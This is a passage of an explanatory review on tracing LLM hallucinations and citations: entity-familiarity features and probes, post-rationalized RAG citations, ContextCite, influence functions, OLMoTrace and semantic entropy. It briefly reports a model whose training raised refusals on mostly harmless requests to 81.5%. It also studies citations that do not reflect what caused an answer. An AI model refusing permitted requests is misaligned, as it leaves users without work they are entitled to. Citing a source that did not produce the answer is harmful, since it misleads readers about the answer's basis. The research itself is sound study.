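Another of their tests used different names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the entire internal state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered 10.6 points of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The internal state at the name therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but that information does not seem to be in this feature.

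These results do not refute the account of Haiku, which is a different model and involved groups of features. But Lindsey and colleagues also relied on unusually strong changes, so the same doubt applies to their experiments. Two other studies suggest that recognising an entity and deciding whether to answer are partly separate:

- Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, could perfectly separate questions about real and invented entities using the internal state of the small Gemma 2 model. However, steering along one of the directions that separated them made the model decline less often, not more.
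- Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar entity-recognition feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Che and Li report that steering this single feature did not improve the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

Some models have a familiarity signal but do not decline to answer. Brzezinka trained probes that separated real from invented Polish names in four models, but three of the models never declined in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. If a model never declines, it would be false to explain an invented answer by saying that the familiar name suppressed the refusal.

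Training a model to refuse more requests in general does not stop it from inventing facts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that the last stages of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on a test of mostly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%. The released model still gave false answers to about 72% of short questions about real entities.

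### Citations that agree and citations that explain

Many systems search for documents, add them to the prompt and have the model cite them in its answer. Even with this evidence in the input, a citation doesn't necessarily explain the answer, because the model may have learned the answer in training and cited a document that happens to agree.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In its example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, recalls "Berlin" from training, and then cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, and a reader can use it to verify the answer, but it is unfaithful because the document did not cause the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports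 the statement and had a causal effect on it. Requiring support makes this stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful", since a document can cause a statement without supporting it.

Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Their citations cannot identify the cause, because the model had not received the documents when it answered. Wallat and colleagues tested a more promising kind of system, in which the model receives the documents first. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The experiment had three steps:

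1. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but never cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

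Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, affecting up to 57% of citations. That figure is hard to apply to ordinary citations, because the added phrase gave the model a new reason to cite the document. In a passage about penguins, the words "Emperor Penguin" might even count as weak support. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that matching words can attract a citation even without a supporting statement.

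A system that cites documents can return a citation that looks like any other even when the documents contributed nothing to the answer. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out.

### Removing documents from the prompt

*ContextCite* (2024) measures which parts of the context caused a statement. It removes different combinations of sources, which can be whole documents or single sentences, and records how probable the original statement remains. It then fits a simpler model that predicts this probability from the sources still present, and scores each source by its weight in that model. With only 32 combinations, the method was better than the alternatives tested at finding sources whose removal made the response less likely.

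The table shows why it helps to remove several sources together. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | All documents | Without the cited document | Without any documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Berlin", recalled from training | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A museum's opening year, stated in one document | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same year, stated in two documents | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Removing only the cited document makes the last answer appear to come from memory, although it depended on the documents as much as the answer above it did. Some of ContextCite's runs would remove both documents, so each document should get part of the credit.

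Removing documents barely changes the probability of "Berlin", so ContextCite should give every source a score near zero. This is the right result when the context contributed nothing, and a citation cannot express it. An interface that shows only the highest-ranked source, or rescales the scores as many heat maps do, would hide this result. To avoid that, the interface could print, beside the scores, the probability of "Berlin" when the model is given no documents.

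When every source scores near zero, the model may have recalled a true fact or invented one, and the scores cannot distinguish the two. A source can also score high without supporting the answer, since the document about nightlife might make "Berlin" more likely just by mentioning the city. A citation therefore needs separate checks for whether the source supports the answer and whether it caused the model to give that answer.

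A correct but unfaithful citation may be good enough for a reader who only wants to verify that Berlin is Germany's capital. It is more of a problem for a company that updates its documents and expects the answers to change. To test whether an answer depends on the cited document, the company could replace "Berlin" with "Bonn" in that document and run the system again. If the answer is still "Berlin", it probably did not come from the cited document.

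### Tracing an answer to the training data

When an answer does not come from the prompt, researchers can look for its source in the training data. *TRAK* (2023) introduced a method for doing this in large models and defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a language model to generate a given fact.

The classic approach uses influence functions. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more, without training the model again:

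influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of the output or the example with respect to the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move in response to the example. A positive result means giving the example more weight would make the output more likely. Large models have billions of parameters, so researchers must approximate the calculation.

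The benchmark used in *TRAK* is another case where support is easily confused with cause. Its designers trained an existing model further on a set of abstracts and kept the facts that it got right after this training but not before. A method scores well if it retrieves abstracts that state the same fact. Retrieving an abstract that helped the model learn the fact without stating it would count as an error, even though the abstract was a cause of the model's answer.

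*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses text matching, a simpler method, to trace a model's output to passages among trillions of training tokens. A sorted index of the training text makes the search fast. Starting from each word of the output, the method finds the longest sequence that appears word for word in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

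*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a short biography of the singer Celine Dion written by a model. The matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "performing at a young age and gained". The first is useful evidence that the model had the chance to learn where Dion was born, because it names both her and her birthplace. The second could come from almost any performer's biography.

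Even a good match does not prove that the model learned the fact from the matching document, since many other documents may state it in different words. Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name interrupted the match.

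Parts of an invented claim often appear in the training data even when the whole claim does not. In "Michael Batkin plays the sport of pickleball", the words "plays the sport of" probably appear in many documents. A reader who sees most of the sentence highlighted as matching might wrongly assume that the training data supports the claim. It would be more useful to report that no document mentions both Batkin and pickleball. If one does, the model may be repeating someone else's error rather than inventing one.

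Influence functions can still rank the training examples for an invented fact. The highest-ranked ones might be pages about pickleball players or about other people called Michael. These pages could have helped cause the output, because the model generalises from them, but none would support the claim. The ranking should include the size of each influence, since all may be close to zero. Users cannot run either method on many models, because both require training data that the developers do not release.

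### What to report about a fabrication

An explanation of "pickleball" can show that the name barely changed the word's probability and that removing any documents from the prompt had no effect. This is good evidence of a guess, but some fabrications depend strongly on the input. A different researcher's name would probably have led Haiku to a different paper, so the title it gave for Karpathy would have a high log ratio even though the answer was false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers into those that come from a strong association with the subject and those that don't. Existing detectors do poorly at distinguishing the first kind from true answers.

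The explanation can also report how familiar the name was to the model, according to a probe or feature. It should say only that this signal was active, and call it a cause of the answer only if researchers have shown that changing it within its natural range affects the answer. A familiar name is also weak evidence that the answer is true. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the internal states of four Polish models separated famous people and places from obscure ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of 42 well-known athletes, and the largest about only 19.

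Resampling provides different evidence. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely they vary:

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers × log of that share)

If five answers about Batkin are tennis, tennis, golf, chess and pickleball, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.33. If all five are pickleball, the entropy is zero.

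Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with a familiarity probe on questions about Polish people and cities. The table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Invented or real name: probe | Invented or real name: entropy | Wrong or right answer: probe | Wrong or right answer: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
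| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The probe was better at recognising invented names, while semantic entropy was more consistent at detecting wrong answers, so the two are worth reporting separately. The figures for wrong answers are less certain, because Qwen3-14B was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities and the judge usually counted Gemma's refusals as correct. Semantic entropy requires five full answers and another model to group them, whereas the probe needs only one run and works before the model writes anything.

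None of these measurements would reliably expose an error that the model repeats every time. If Haiku attributed the same wrong paper to Karpathy in all five samples, the semantic entropy would be zero, his name would seem familiar, and the title would depend strongly on his name. A true answer could produce the same results, so the reader would still have to look up who wrote the paper.
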